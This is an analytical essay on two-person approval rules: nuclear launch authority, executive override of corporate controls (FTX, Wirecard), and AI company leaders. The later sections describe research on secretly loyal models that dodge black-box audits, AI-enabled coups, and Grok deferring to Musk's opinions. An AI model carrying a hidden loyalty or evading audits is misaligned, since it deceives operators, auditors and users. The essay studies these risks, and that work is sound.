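Betts and Waxman proposed to give such objections a legal basis. The secretary of defense would have to certify that a launch order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Either could name someone to act in their place. The requirement would not apply while the United States was under enemy attack.

Singh compared this kind of "concurrence" with a ban on using nuclear weapons first, a requirement for prior approval by Congress, and leaving the president's power as it is. He favored concurrence because it would preserve secrecy, take little time and spare military officers from judging the president's legal case.

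The proposal would involve more people, but most of the argument would still apply. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. They would certify only that the order was genuine and legal, and Singh accepts that they might certify an order both considered a mistake. The president or a successor could cancel a requirement created by executive order, and might ignore one created by statute, calling it unconstitutional.

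Singh recognized these weaknesses, including the danger that presidents would fill the two posts with "hacks, relatives and so on". He answered that dismissing an attorney general during a nuclear crisis would cause a political crisis too, and that fear of this would deter most presidents. He also wanted the Senate to examine nominees for the two posts more carefully, but that would help only if the officials it confirmed were still in office when the order came. In 1973 Bork was already next in line, so Nixon did not have to wait for the Senate to confirm anyone new.

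Dismissing an official who refuses to concur may also do a president less political damage than it seems. Singh cites a survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, which found that most Americans would support a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians in a hypothetical war with Iran. A president who expected public support would have less reason to fear dismissing the official. Concurrence would therefore be more useful against a hasty president who still cared about the consequences than against a determined one.

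Knight-Boyle raises the objection that requiring a second official's consent might leave the United States unable to respond to an attack if that official is dead, out of reach or disagrees. Naming deputies would reduce this risk. If three officials are each unreachable 10 percent of the time, and their absences are independent, all three are unreachable only 0.1 percent of the time. But an attack on Washington could easily remove all three together. Deputies also give the president more people to ask for consent, particularly if he can claim that he could not reach the first one.

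### The case for speed and clear command

Speed is the main argument for letting one person decide. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that time. Once warning systems detected the attack and officers briefed the president, he might have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The former CIA director Michael Hayden said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

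This argument applies to retaliation, and many reformers accept it. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, observes that earlier reforms aimed to prevent unauthorized launches, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. A president who is starting a nuclear exchange usually has time to ask someone else first.

But if the rule waives the second consent when the country is under attack, somebody must decide when that exception applies. The answer may be unclear if missiles are still in flight, the warning might be false, or the enemy has used a biological weapon instead of a nuclear one. If the president alone decides, he can exempt himself from the requirement. If someone else decides, an argument over definitions could delay the response to a real attack.

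Singh thinks deadlock is the greater danger of shared authority because it makes threats less believable. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. A president who first needed open permission from Congress could not credibly have made that threat. The example is weaker than it looks, because the U.S. government had already privately ruled out using nuclear weapons, and analysts disagree about whether the warning deterred Iraq.

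*Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017) reports that all three witnesses at the 2017 hearing urged caution about changing the procedures. Kehler was concerned that changes or conflicting signals could undermine deterrence and the confidence of people in the nuclear forces. "When we come up with fixes, we create other problems," he said, according to The Cipher Brief. His concern has some force, because a crew that has heard of a dispute between the president and the attorney general might hesitate over a genuine order during an attack. But it is a weaker reason to let one person start a nuclear war when there is time to ask others.

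### Giving Congress a say

Congress is the only approver in these proposals whose members the president neither appoints nor dismisses. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. Under an earlier version, even a declaration of war had to specifically authorize nuclear use, and the president could not have answered a devastating biological attack with nuclear weapons until Congress agreed.

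Other bills would do less. Representative Scott Peters's Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025 would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. *HR 8902* (2022), a U.S. House bill, would have required the secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. Notification would let lawmakers protest, but the president wouldn't have to wait for their answer.

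None of these ideas has come close to becoming law. In 1972 the Senate voted 68 to 10 against an amendment by William Fulbright that would have required prior approval from Congress or a declaration of war. The Markey-Lieu bill of 2017 had 81 cosponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, but neither chamber voted on it. Dumbacher thinks the more recent bills are unlikely to advance.

Sharing authority with Congress could also produce deadlock, if the House authorized a first strike and the Senate refused, and a public debate could warn the enemy. These are serious drawbacks if a first strike is sometimes necessary. Someone who thinks it almost never is would see deadlock as a useful safeguard, because it would prevent a first strike. Much of the dispute over procedure therefore comes from disagreement about how often the United States might need to use nuclear weapons first.

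Events in 2026 also raised the question of whether a president would obey such a law. On 7 April, during the war with Iran, Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The Los Angeles Times article quoted this threat in arguing that presidents should have to consult congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump showed many psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use.

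In June both chambers of Congress voted to direct Trump to withdraw American forces from the war, but in a kind of resolution that has no legal force. A binding measure failed in the Senate the next day, after Trump met Republican senators over lunch and two senators changed sides. This account comes from Common Dreams' *If Congress Can No Longer Stop an Unauthorized War* (2026), an opinion article hostile to the administration. The article also quotes the secretary of state as calling the War Powers Act, the 1973 law meant to limit wars that Congress has not authorized, "unconstitutional, 100%".

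By late October, Congress had adjourned until after the midterm elections, and the annual defense bill, which could have included new limits, was stalled in the Senate. War on the Rocks reports that the administration had denied that some provisions of the previous year's bill could limit the administration's power, and had refused to follow others. Congress cannot enforce such provisions directly. It has to withhold money, investigate or impeach, which would probably take too long to stop a missile.

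A law could still change how officers respond to an order. An officer who refuses must now argue that the strike itself is illegal, which is hard to establish in a war. If a statute required approval from Congress, the officer would need to know only whether Congress had given it. Betts and Waxman wrote that their own proposal aimed to put "insubordination on firmer legal footing", and the same reasoning applies here. To use invented figures, if a clear law reduced the chance that each of two senior officers would obey from 90 to 50 percent, the chance that both would obey would fall from 81 to 25 percent. A president who rejected the law would presumably tell the officers to ignore it, but they would have a definite rule to cite against him.

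### India and Russia

Other nuclear states divide the decision differently. Singh places the United States at the centralized end of the range, near Britain, France and North Korea. He considers decision-making more collective in India, China, Israel and Pakistan. Russia appears to fall in between, although it is hard to establish exactly who has authority there.

India's government announced in 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly each have a briefcase linked to the nuclear command system. It is unclear whether the president needs either of the others to agree, or whether their briefcases are mainly backups in case he is killed.

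Even if Russia requires a second consent, the president appoints both of the other men and can dismiss them, so the second premise still applies. An Indian prime minister also chooses his ministers, but he depends on a majority in parliament. If he leads a coalition, a minister from another party can threaten to bring down the government, and dismissing that minister may have the same effect. As long as the prime minister needs the other party's votes, such a minister is more independent than an American cabinet officer.

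## Executives who override their company's controls

A chief executive has far less power than a president, and courts, regulators and outside auditors can examine his actions. But inside the company, he can choose, instruct and replace the people who approve payments and keep the books. When managers use this authority to bypass or manipulate controls that bind everyone below them, auditors call it management override.

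### Why auditors assume the risk in every company

Suppose a company requires one employee to enter each sale in its books and another to approve it. A finance director who wants to inflate the year's profit tells the first employee to record a $5 million sale that never happened. She tells the second to approve it and says the paperwork will follow. Both do as she asks. The records show that one person entered the sale and another approved it, as the rule requires.

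The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing rules that many countries adopt. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The standard says auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees, because managers can often manipulate the records or override controls designed to stop employees from committing similar frauds. The risk of managers overriding controls varies, but the IAASB considers it "present in all entities".

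Auditors can normally do less testing of their own where they find that a company's controls work well, but not when the risk is that managers will override those controls. The IAASB requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk at every company, partly because nobody can predict how managers will do it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States, takes the same view. Its *AS 2401* warns that managers can direct employees to commit fraud or ask for their help, and tells auditors to stay skeptical even if past experience has convinced them that the managers are honest.

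In a small firm with few formal controls, an owner who personally authorizes every payment may prevent employees from stealing. The IAASB accepts this but adds that when one person dominates a firm, that person can more easily override its controls.

### The tests auditors must run

Auditors first test journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts. They must ask the people who prepare the accounts about unusual activity, obtain evidence that their list of entries is complete, and examine some entries made at the end of the reporting period. They must also consider testing entries from the rest of the year. The PCAOB's warning signs include round numbers, seldom-used accounts, late entries with little explanation, and entries by people who don't usually make them.

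The finance director's invented sale of exactly $5 million, entered on 31 December, might attract attention. If she knows what auditors look for, she can make it $4,983,217 and have the usual clerk enter it in October. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to make some of their work unpredictable, for example by visiting a site unannounced or testing accounts they would normally consider too small to examine.

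In the second test, auditors compare a company's earlier estimates, such as the share of its bills that would go unpaid, with what actually happened. A company that expected 2 percent to go unpaid, when the true figure was 5 percent, may have been unlucky. If its estimates are wrong every year in a way that raises reported profit, its managers are probably choosing them for that reason.

Auditors must also ask why the company made any large transaction outside its normal business. The PCAOB tells them to read the documents, find out whether the other party could afford the deal, and check that the company approved it under its own procedures. The last check is weak against the company's leaders, who can usually obtain that approval.

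Auditors do not always carry out these tests properly. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025) lists common failings that PCAOB staff found. Some auditors never checked that their list of entries was complete, and some tested none of the entries that met their own criteria for possible fraud. Even a careful auditor can accept a forged document, because auditors are not trained to authenticate documents and a third party may be colluding with management.

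An auditor who suspects senior managers must take the matter to the board or its audit committee. That is of little use if the same people run the company and sit on its board. Auditors also usually carry out their tests after the event, so the tests may expose an override but rarely prevent one.

### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about people who defrauded the organizations they worked for. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The following table compares the cases by the main perpetrator's rank, leaving out the 2 percent that fell into none of the groups.

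| Rank | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41 percent | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41 percent | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16 percent | $475,000 | 23 months |

The previous edition's figures were similar. Owners and executives committed 19 percent of the frauds in that edition, with a median loss of $500,000, according to ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024).

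Medians understate the share of the money that executives took, because a few of their frauds were very large. Owners and executives account for about 44 percent of the total losses across the three ranks, calculated by multiplying the number of cases at each rank by the average loss.

Losses also rose with the number of people involved. Perpetrators who acted alone made up 51 percent of cases and caused a median loss of $55,000. Pairs made up 18 percent, with a median of $125,000, and groups of three or more made up 31 percent, with a median of $324,000. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around more controls, but a bigger scheme may simply need more people. The figures also do not measure how often two approvers collude, because some accomplices were suppliers or customers who had no authority to approve anything.

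The examiners named override as the main weakness in 19 percent of all cases, and at almost the same rate whatever the fraudster's rank. One might expect a higher rate among executives if override is a power of leadership. The figures may understate the difference between ranks because examiners chose only one main weakness per case, and in a fifth of the executives' cases they chose "poor tone at the top", which could describe much the same behavior.

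None of this shows how common executive fraud is. ACFE asked each member for the largest case they had recently investigated, and counted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. Frauds that nobody discovered or investigated are therefore missing. Executives' frauds are probably the most likely to be missing, because executives can discourage an investigation, and 59 percent of the respondents were in-house examiners for a single organization.

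The study also doesn't count honest executives, so the 16 percent is not the chance that an executive will commit fraud. It cannot separate the effect of authority over approvers from that of access to larger sums. It also leaves out any frauds that a second signature deterred, so it is poor evidence of how much a two-person rule prevents. It is still good evidence that executives' frauds, once found, tend to be larger and to have run longer than other people's.

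After discovery, owners and executives were also more likely to receive no internal punishment (12 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent each for employees and managers).

### FTX: an exemption written into the code

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Customers could borrow to make larger bets, and software protected the exchange by closing a losing bet before the customer's own money ran out. Suppose a customer put up $1,000, borrowed $4,000 and bought $5,000 of bitcoin. If the price fell 15 percent, she would have $250 of her own money left, and the software might sell her bitcoin to repay the loan. Without that sale, if the price fell 30 percent, her bitcoin would be worth $500 less than she owed, and the exchange or its other customers might have to bear the loss.

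FTX advertised a protection called auto-liquidation but exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried and Wang owned. Coinspeaker's *Former FTX Crypto Engineer Nishad Singh Fined $3.7M by CFTC, Avoids Prison* reports that in 2019 Singh added a setting called "allow negative", which let Alameda's balance fall below zero. In August 2020 he exempted Alameda from auto-liquidation. Alameda's credit limit also rose, and Wang testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that it eventually reached $65 billion.

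In a December 2022 complaint, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2022), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that executives including Wang wrote the features behind the exemption "at Bankman-Fried's direction". It later alleged the same of Singh in a separate complaint. Caroline Ellison, who came to run Alameda, knew of the arrangement and consented to it, according to *Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang, and Nishad Singh*, a release by the SEC, the US securities regulator. The CFTC alleged that, beyond them, only "a small circle of insiders" knew that Alameda was using customers' deposits. Reuters also reported that investors, customers and most employees did not know.

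Singh also helped hide the result. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the CFTC alleged that he moved $8 billion of Alameda's liabilities to an account that Bankman-Fried called "the weird Korean account". The debt would not have shown up in Alameda's own balance, much as Nick Leeson hid his losses at Barings in account 88888.

These were allegations when the regulators filed them, but Wang, Singh and Ellison pleaded guilty to criminal charges and testified against Bankman-Fried. He denied intending to defraud anyone. A jury convicted him in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

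Bankman-Fried got around his company's controls mainly by changing the rule. The software still liquidated everyone else's accounts automatically, but it no longer treated Alameda's overdraft as a breach, so no employee had to approve the overdraft each time it grew. The IAASB lists changing a computer program's logic as one way managers can override controls.

He also used the power to instruct, since he needed engineers to make the change. Requiring two engineers to approve it would have done little to stop him. Singh and Wang could have approved each other's code, and Wang, a part-owner of Alameda, stood to profit. A reviewer from outside their circle might have asked why one customer could owe unlimited amounts. The secrecy suggests that the insiders expected others to object if they found out.

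### Wirecard: confirmations from a chosen trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018. It attributed much of its profit to partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed payments in markets where Wirecard had no license of its own. Wirecard said a trustee held the proceeds for it in escrow accounts, which by 2020 supposedly contained €1.9 billion.

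Each year Wirecard's executives needed an outside auditor, EY, to sign off on the company's reported bank balance. An auditor can check a balance by writing directly to the bank, using contact details that the company did not provide. For several years EY instead relied on documents from Wirecard and its trustee to verify money said to be at a bank in Singapore. Wirecard had chosen the trustee, so he was not the independent second source he appeared to be.

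In late 2019 Wirecard changed trustees, from a firm in Singapore to a lawyer in Manila, and according to new documents, the money was held at two Philippine banks. Both banks later said the documents were false and Wirecard was not their client. One bank suspended a junior manager whose signature appeared on a document. The Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system.

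In May 2022 a court in Munich declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void. The civil ruling did not settle which executives were responsible. At the criminal trial, which opened in Munich that December, Oliver Bellenhaus, the former head of Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary, testified that the partner business was fictitious. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, denied the charges and argued that the business was real and that others had stolen the proceeds.

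According to the prosecution, Wirecard's executives mainly used their power to choose compliant people, though they also gave instructions to subordinates, who helped produce false records. They did not have to instruct EY or change any auditing rule, as long as EY accepted the word of trustees whom Wirecard had selected. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may receive a false confirmation from a third party colluding with management.

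In 2018 Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, began an inquiry into suspected false contracts there. Jan Marsalek, who ran the company's Asian business, took over supervising the inquiry, and Gill was forced out. Marsalek fled in June 2020, before German police could arrest him. Letting an executive supervise an inquiry into his own business has the same effect as letting him choose his own approver.

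### Who stopped them

Nobody in FTX's chain of command ended Alameda's exemption. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details from a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTX's digital token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all because it had let Alameda use their deposits. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Customers did not have to know about the code to ask for their money back, and Bankman-Fried could not order them to wait.

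The *Financial Times* obtained documents from Gill and published a series of articles about Wirecard from January 2019. Under pressure from the articles, Wirecard's supervisory board, which in a German company oversees the executives, hired the accounting firm KPMG that October for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the partner business. In June the Philippine banks disowned the documents attributed to them, and EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

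EY was therefore outside the chain of command both when it approved the accounts and when it finally refused. The difference was that it now had answers from the banks themselves. Germany's financial regulator was also independent of management, but in 2019 it temporarily banned investors from placing new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

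These cases are famous because they ended in collapse, so they don't show how often insiders stop an executive. If a finance officer refuses to make a false entry and persuades her boss to drop the idea, the incident leaves no court record.

Wider evidence suggests that insiders matter more as sources of information than the collapses of FTX and Wirecard imply. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds in ACFE's study, nearly three times as many as any other method, and employees supplied more than half of those tips. External auditors were the first to detect 4 percent of the cases from sub-Saharan Africa and none of those from the Asia-Pacific region. Gill could give documents to people Wirecard's executives could not fire, even though he could not block an entry in the company's books or keep control of his own inquiry.

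## What the leaders of an AI company can do when every approval rule is followed

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the written instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or video games. xAI said an employee had broken company policy by making an unauthorized change and had circumvented the existing code review (Newsday, 2025). The company promised to publish Grok's instructions and to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI did not disclose who had made the change.

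xAI had blamed an employee once before. In February 2025 Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had changed the instructions without asking anyone, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company blamed a former OpenAI employee.

If xAI's accounts are right, a second reviewer could have stopped both changes. Each had one author, and the company disowned the result as soon as the public noticed.

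### Changes that followed the owner's complaints

In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk publicly accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the Times measured the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different instructions xAI had used over time. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May instructions and named the left under the July ones.

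Musk also objected when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. He said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns, according to WBUR (2025).

These changes had limits. Days after the July instruction, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the wording. By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right but about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which suggests the instructions caused much of the slant.

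Musk's complaints, his promises to fix the answers, and the later changes are on record, but accounts of what he told his staff in private are mostly allegations. Ashley St. Clair, who was in a custody dispute with Musk, said he often showed her messages in which he told xAI engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for bold and unapologetic. Her claim appears in a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

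Nobody outside xAI has established who wrote the July instructions, who reviewed them, or whether Musk saw the wording. But the new review rule could have done little to stop them if Musk wanted them. Suppose one engineer drafts the line that the owner has publicly asked for, and another reviews it. The reviewer can check for typing errors and unwanted side effects, and perhaps she should have foreseen the praise of Hitler. But she can't reject the change as unauthorized, because the company authorized it.

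Publishing the instructions lets outsiders object to a change but not block it, and they depend on the company to publish everything. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found that a line xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from the history of instructions the company had published. He thought the manual process was clearly inadequate and that xAI should update its public record automatically.

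### How AI labor could replace reluctant subordinates

People still had to write Grok's instructions, and most of what a leader wants takes many more people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that advanced AI could end a leader's dependence on other people, and they worry that one person or a small group could use it to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They consider the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try.

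The authors identify three risk factors:

1. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
2. Someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve an institution while advancing that person's interests.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to AI with powerful abilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

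All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the first two also require institutions such as governments and armies to use it widely.

The first risk factor matters most for two-person rules. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, each of whom might refuse, delay or talk. At FTX, Bankman-Fried needed engineers to write Alameda's exemption into the software. An executive whose AI systems write, test and install code needs fewer people, and those systems might lack an employee's scruples, fear of prison or contacts in the press.

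Suppose a company requires one party to propose a change to a model's training, a second to review it and a third to check its security. If three employees do this work, an executive who wants an improper change has to get all three to go along with it. But if AI agents do all of it on the executive's instructions, they and the executive are effectively one party and, in terms of the obedience model described earlier, nobody is left who might refuse.

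The authors do not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default. They expect pressure for the systems to respect laws and ethical norms, especially in government, but worry that leaders will win arguments about the details. In one of their scenarios, a company trains an AI system to work as an engineer and follow any legal instruction. Some employees ask for ethical limits too, but management replies that these would hurt productivity. The system then follows unethical but legal instructions, including some that could later help someone take power.

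Part of the shift from human to AI labor has already begun. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025 (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). He still chose what to build. A company can hand nearly all of its labor to AI and still require two people to approve the most dangerous acts. Those people could still refuse, but they would come from a handful picked by the leadership, and they might no longer understand the work well enough to know what they were approving.

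### Hidden loyalties

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without anyone telling operators, auditors or users. They name AI company executives and hostile states as possible beneficiaries. They think public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as a published instruction to favor someone. Neither works against a hidden loyalty, and an approver who knew about the model only from the company's documents would miss it too.

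In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how hard a secret loyalty is to find by training small open models to favor one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behave normally. Auditors who could only question the models, and did not know which politician to ask about, could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones. Even when the auditors knew the name, none of five standard techniques exposed the loyalty in more than 17 percent of attempts. Checking the training data worked much better, although it became less precise when the examples that revealed the loyalty made up a smaller share of the data.

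The experiment suggests that an auditor needs the training data as well as the finished model, and a company's leaders decide who sees that data. It doesn't show that an executive could do the same to a major model unnoticed, because these models were far smaller than the leading ones and were trained to be loyal to a politician, not to the head of the company that made them.

A model can also defer to a leader without anyone intending it. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, when someone asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, noted that xAI had built it, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If this explanation is right, nobody had requested the behavior,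 so approvers had no request to reject.

Kwon and colleagues stress that people can already train narrow hidden loyalties into open models. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalties" for the more serious case of models that would scheme for someone across many situations without a specific trigger. They judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but may acquire them in the near future. The two papers are compatible, because the experiment by Kwon and colleagues produced only the narrow kind.

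In 2026 Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to its own staff, some customers, and partners who would use it to defend important systems. This gave the defenders time to repair weaknesses before rivals released similar models, but it also let one company decide who could use a strategically important capability first. How much such exclusive access adds to the risk depends mainly on how long it lasts. A lead matters less if competitors catch up within a few months, but Forethought's paper argues that even a lead that short could become a very large advantage once AI speeds up AI research.

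### Are executives the right people to worry about?

There are good reasons to doubt that the head of an AI company would attempt anything like a coup. Such people are already rich and influential, and they would risk prison for an uncertain gain. Coups are also rare in mature democracies, and none of the cases at xAI came close to one.

Davidson and his coauthors argue that a leader can want an obedient AI workforce for ordinary reasons, such as speed or fewer arguments, long before he wants to misuse it. If a crisis or grievance later gives him a motive, he may already have the means. They also think safeguards could prevent some leaders from ever considering seizing power, because leaders might contemplate it only when they see a clear opportunity.

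Another objection is that too many people would notice. Davidson and his coauthors largely accepted this for the AI of 2025, because giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty would then have taken a lot of technical work. Suppose that everyone who knows about a scheme has a 10 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 88 percent. If three know, it is 27 percent. The protection therefore depends on how many people the scheme requires, and AI labor would reduce that number. Involving several people does not guarantee exposure even now, since FTX's small circle of insiders kept Alameda's exemption secret for more than two years.

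Other researchers emphasize different attackers. Banerjee and Aarne name states, insiders, misaligned AI agents (systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) and terrorist groups. In their opening scenario, Chinese intelligence officers steal the logins of engineers at an American AI company and corrupt its coding model. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note that Forethought published in January 2026, also lists foreign powers, company employees and misaligned AI as possible attackers. Outside attackers are more familiar, since states already spend heavily on breaking into computer networks and nobody has yet caught an AI executive planting a hidden loyalty in a model.

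Many defenses work against both foreign spies and a company's own executives. For example, records of who changed the training data can expose either. But while a security team can report a spy to the chief executive, it needs another channel for reporting misconduct by the chief executive.

Some measures against outsiders can increase the danger from leaders. RAND's tight limits on who may copy a model's weights, for example, make theft harder, but they also leave fewer people who can see what the leadership is doing. Forethought's paper warns that companies may restrict access to the most powerful abilities for good security reasons while the chief executive demands unmonitored access. The danger in that case comes from exempting the chief executive, so a company that guards against outside attackers should apply its access rules to its leaders too.

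### Whom staff resistance has constrained

The best-known employee revolt at an AI company helped its chief executive regain his job. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

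The employees had mixed motives. Many admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse, and a planned share sale would have made many of them rich. They constrained the only body with the authority to dismiss the chief executive. The episode shows that staff have enormous power when a company can't function without them, and that a popular leader may be able to turn this power against his overseers.

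In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter opposing their leaders' decision to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest constrained Google's leaders for a time, but in February 2025 the company removed the weapons pledge.

At xAI, reported objections seem to have achieved less. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, safety teams at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Their investigation relies mostly on former employees, some of them anonymous. X gave every account access to the image editor in December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that the tool produced about 3 million sexualized images over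 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors.

The same investigation found that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Three of the senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behavior announced in early December that they were leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that some former employees blamed the lack of safety standards, but Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to work faster. The departures are therefore weak evidence of protest. Even when someone does leave in protest, the leadership loses a skilled employee but is also rid of a person who might have refused its next instruction.

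Devin Kim, an engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, after he had complained repeatedly about safety and shortly before he was due to present his concerns to the company's leaders. No court had ruled on the claim when Bloomberg reported it in *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If the claim is true, xAI used the power of replacement described in the earlier argument about two-person rules.

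In January 2026, after a public outcry over the images, X said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, in places where such images are illegal. The Washington Post found that American users could still make such images in the Grok app. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Unlike the safety teams, the regulators had authority that Musk had not given them and could not withdraw.

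Staff seem to have the most influence when many of them act together, in public, on a decision that their employer can't carry out alone. Few requests for approval meet those conditions. An approver usually considers one request by herself and may not be allowed to discuss it.

### Can a model refuse its own developer?

If AI systems take over the work of people who might have refused, developers could train the systems to refuse instead. Anthropic has adopted this idea in its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. The constitution tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It gives much the same reason as Forethought's paper. Past seizures of power needed many people to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to provide a similar check.

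Under the constitution, Claude should judge legitimacy by how someone is gaining power, whether that power will remain subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. By these tests, an executive can legitimately ask for help winning customers with a better product, but not for help hiding a model's loyalty from regulators.

Such a refusal could stop misuse of the ordinary model by an executive, a junior employee or a thief with a stolen login. Replacing the model with a more compliant one is harder than replacing a clerk. Nixon needed only one willing official to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, but if every copy of a model refuses, asking another copy may not help.

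If an AI model refuses an executive's request, the executive can ask again in different words. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, so the real chance could be much lower, or higher if the executive learns from each refusal. An employee who received 100 improper requests from her employer would probably tell someone, but the model's refusals may be recorded only in a log that the executive controls.

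A leader can also make a request without revealing its purpose. Each part of a harmful project may look like ordinary programming or research, and Forethought's paper points out that an AI system may lack the context to judge whether an action is illegal. Missile crews have the same difficulty when they receive a launch message. A leader with a capable AI adviser could use it to write a justification that other AI systems would accept.

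Most importantly, Anthropic trains Claude and can train it differently. Claude's constitution covers general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has some specialized models that the constitution doesn't fully apply to. According to Forethought's paper, employees at AI companies can often use "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards. A leader with access to such a model would not need to persuade the public version to help.

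Under the constitution, Claude should also not resist correction. It may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage its overseers, or try to prevent them from retraining it or shutting it down. Anthropic has a strong reason for this limit, since training is imperfect and a model that resisted its developers whenever it considered them illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgment were wrong. But the limit also means that the company can end a refusal by changing the model.

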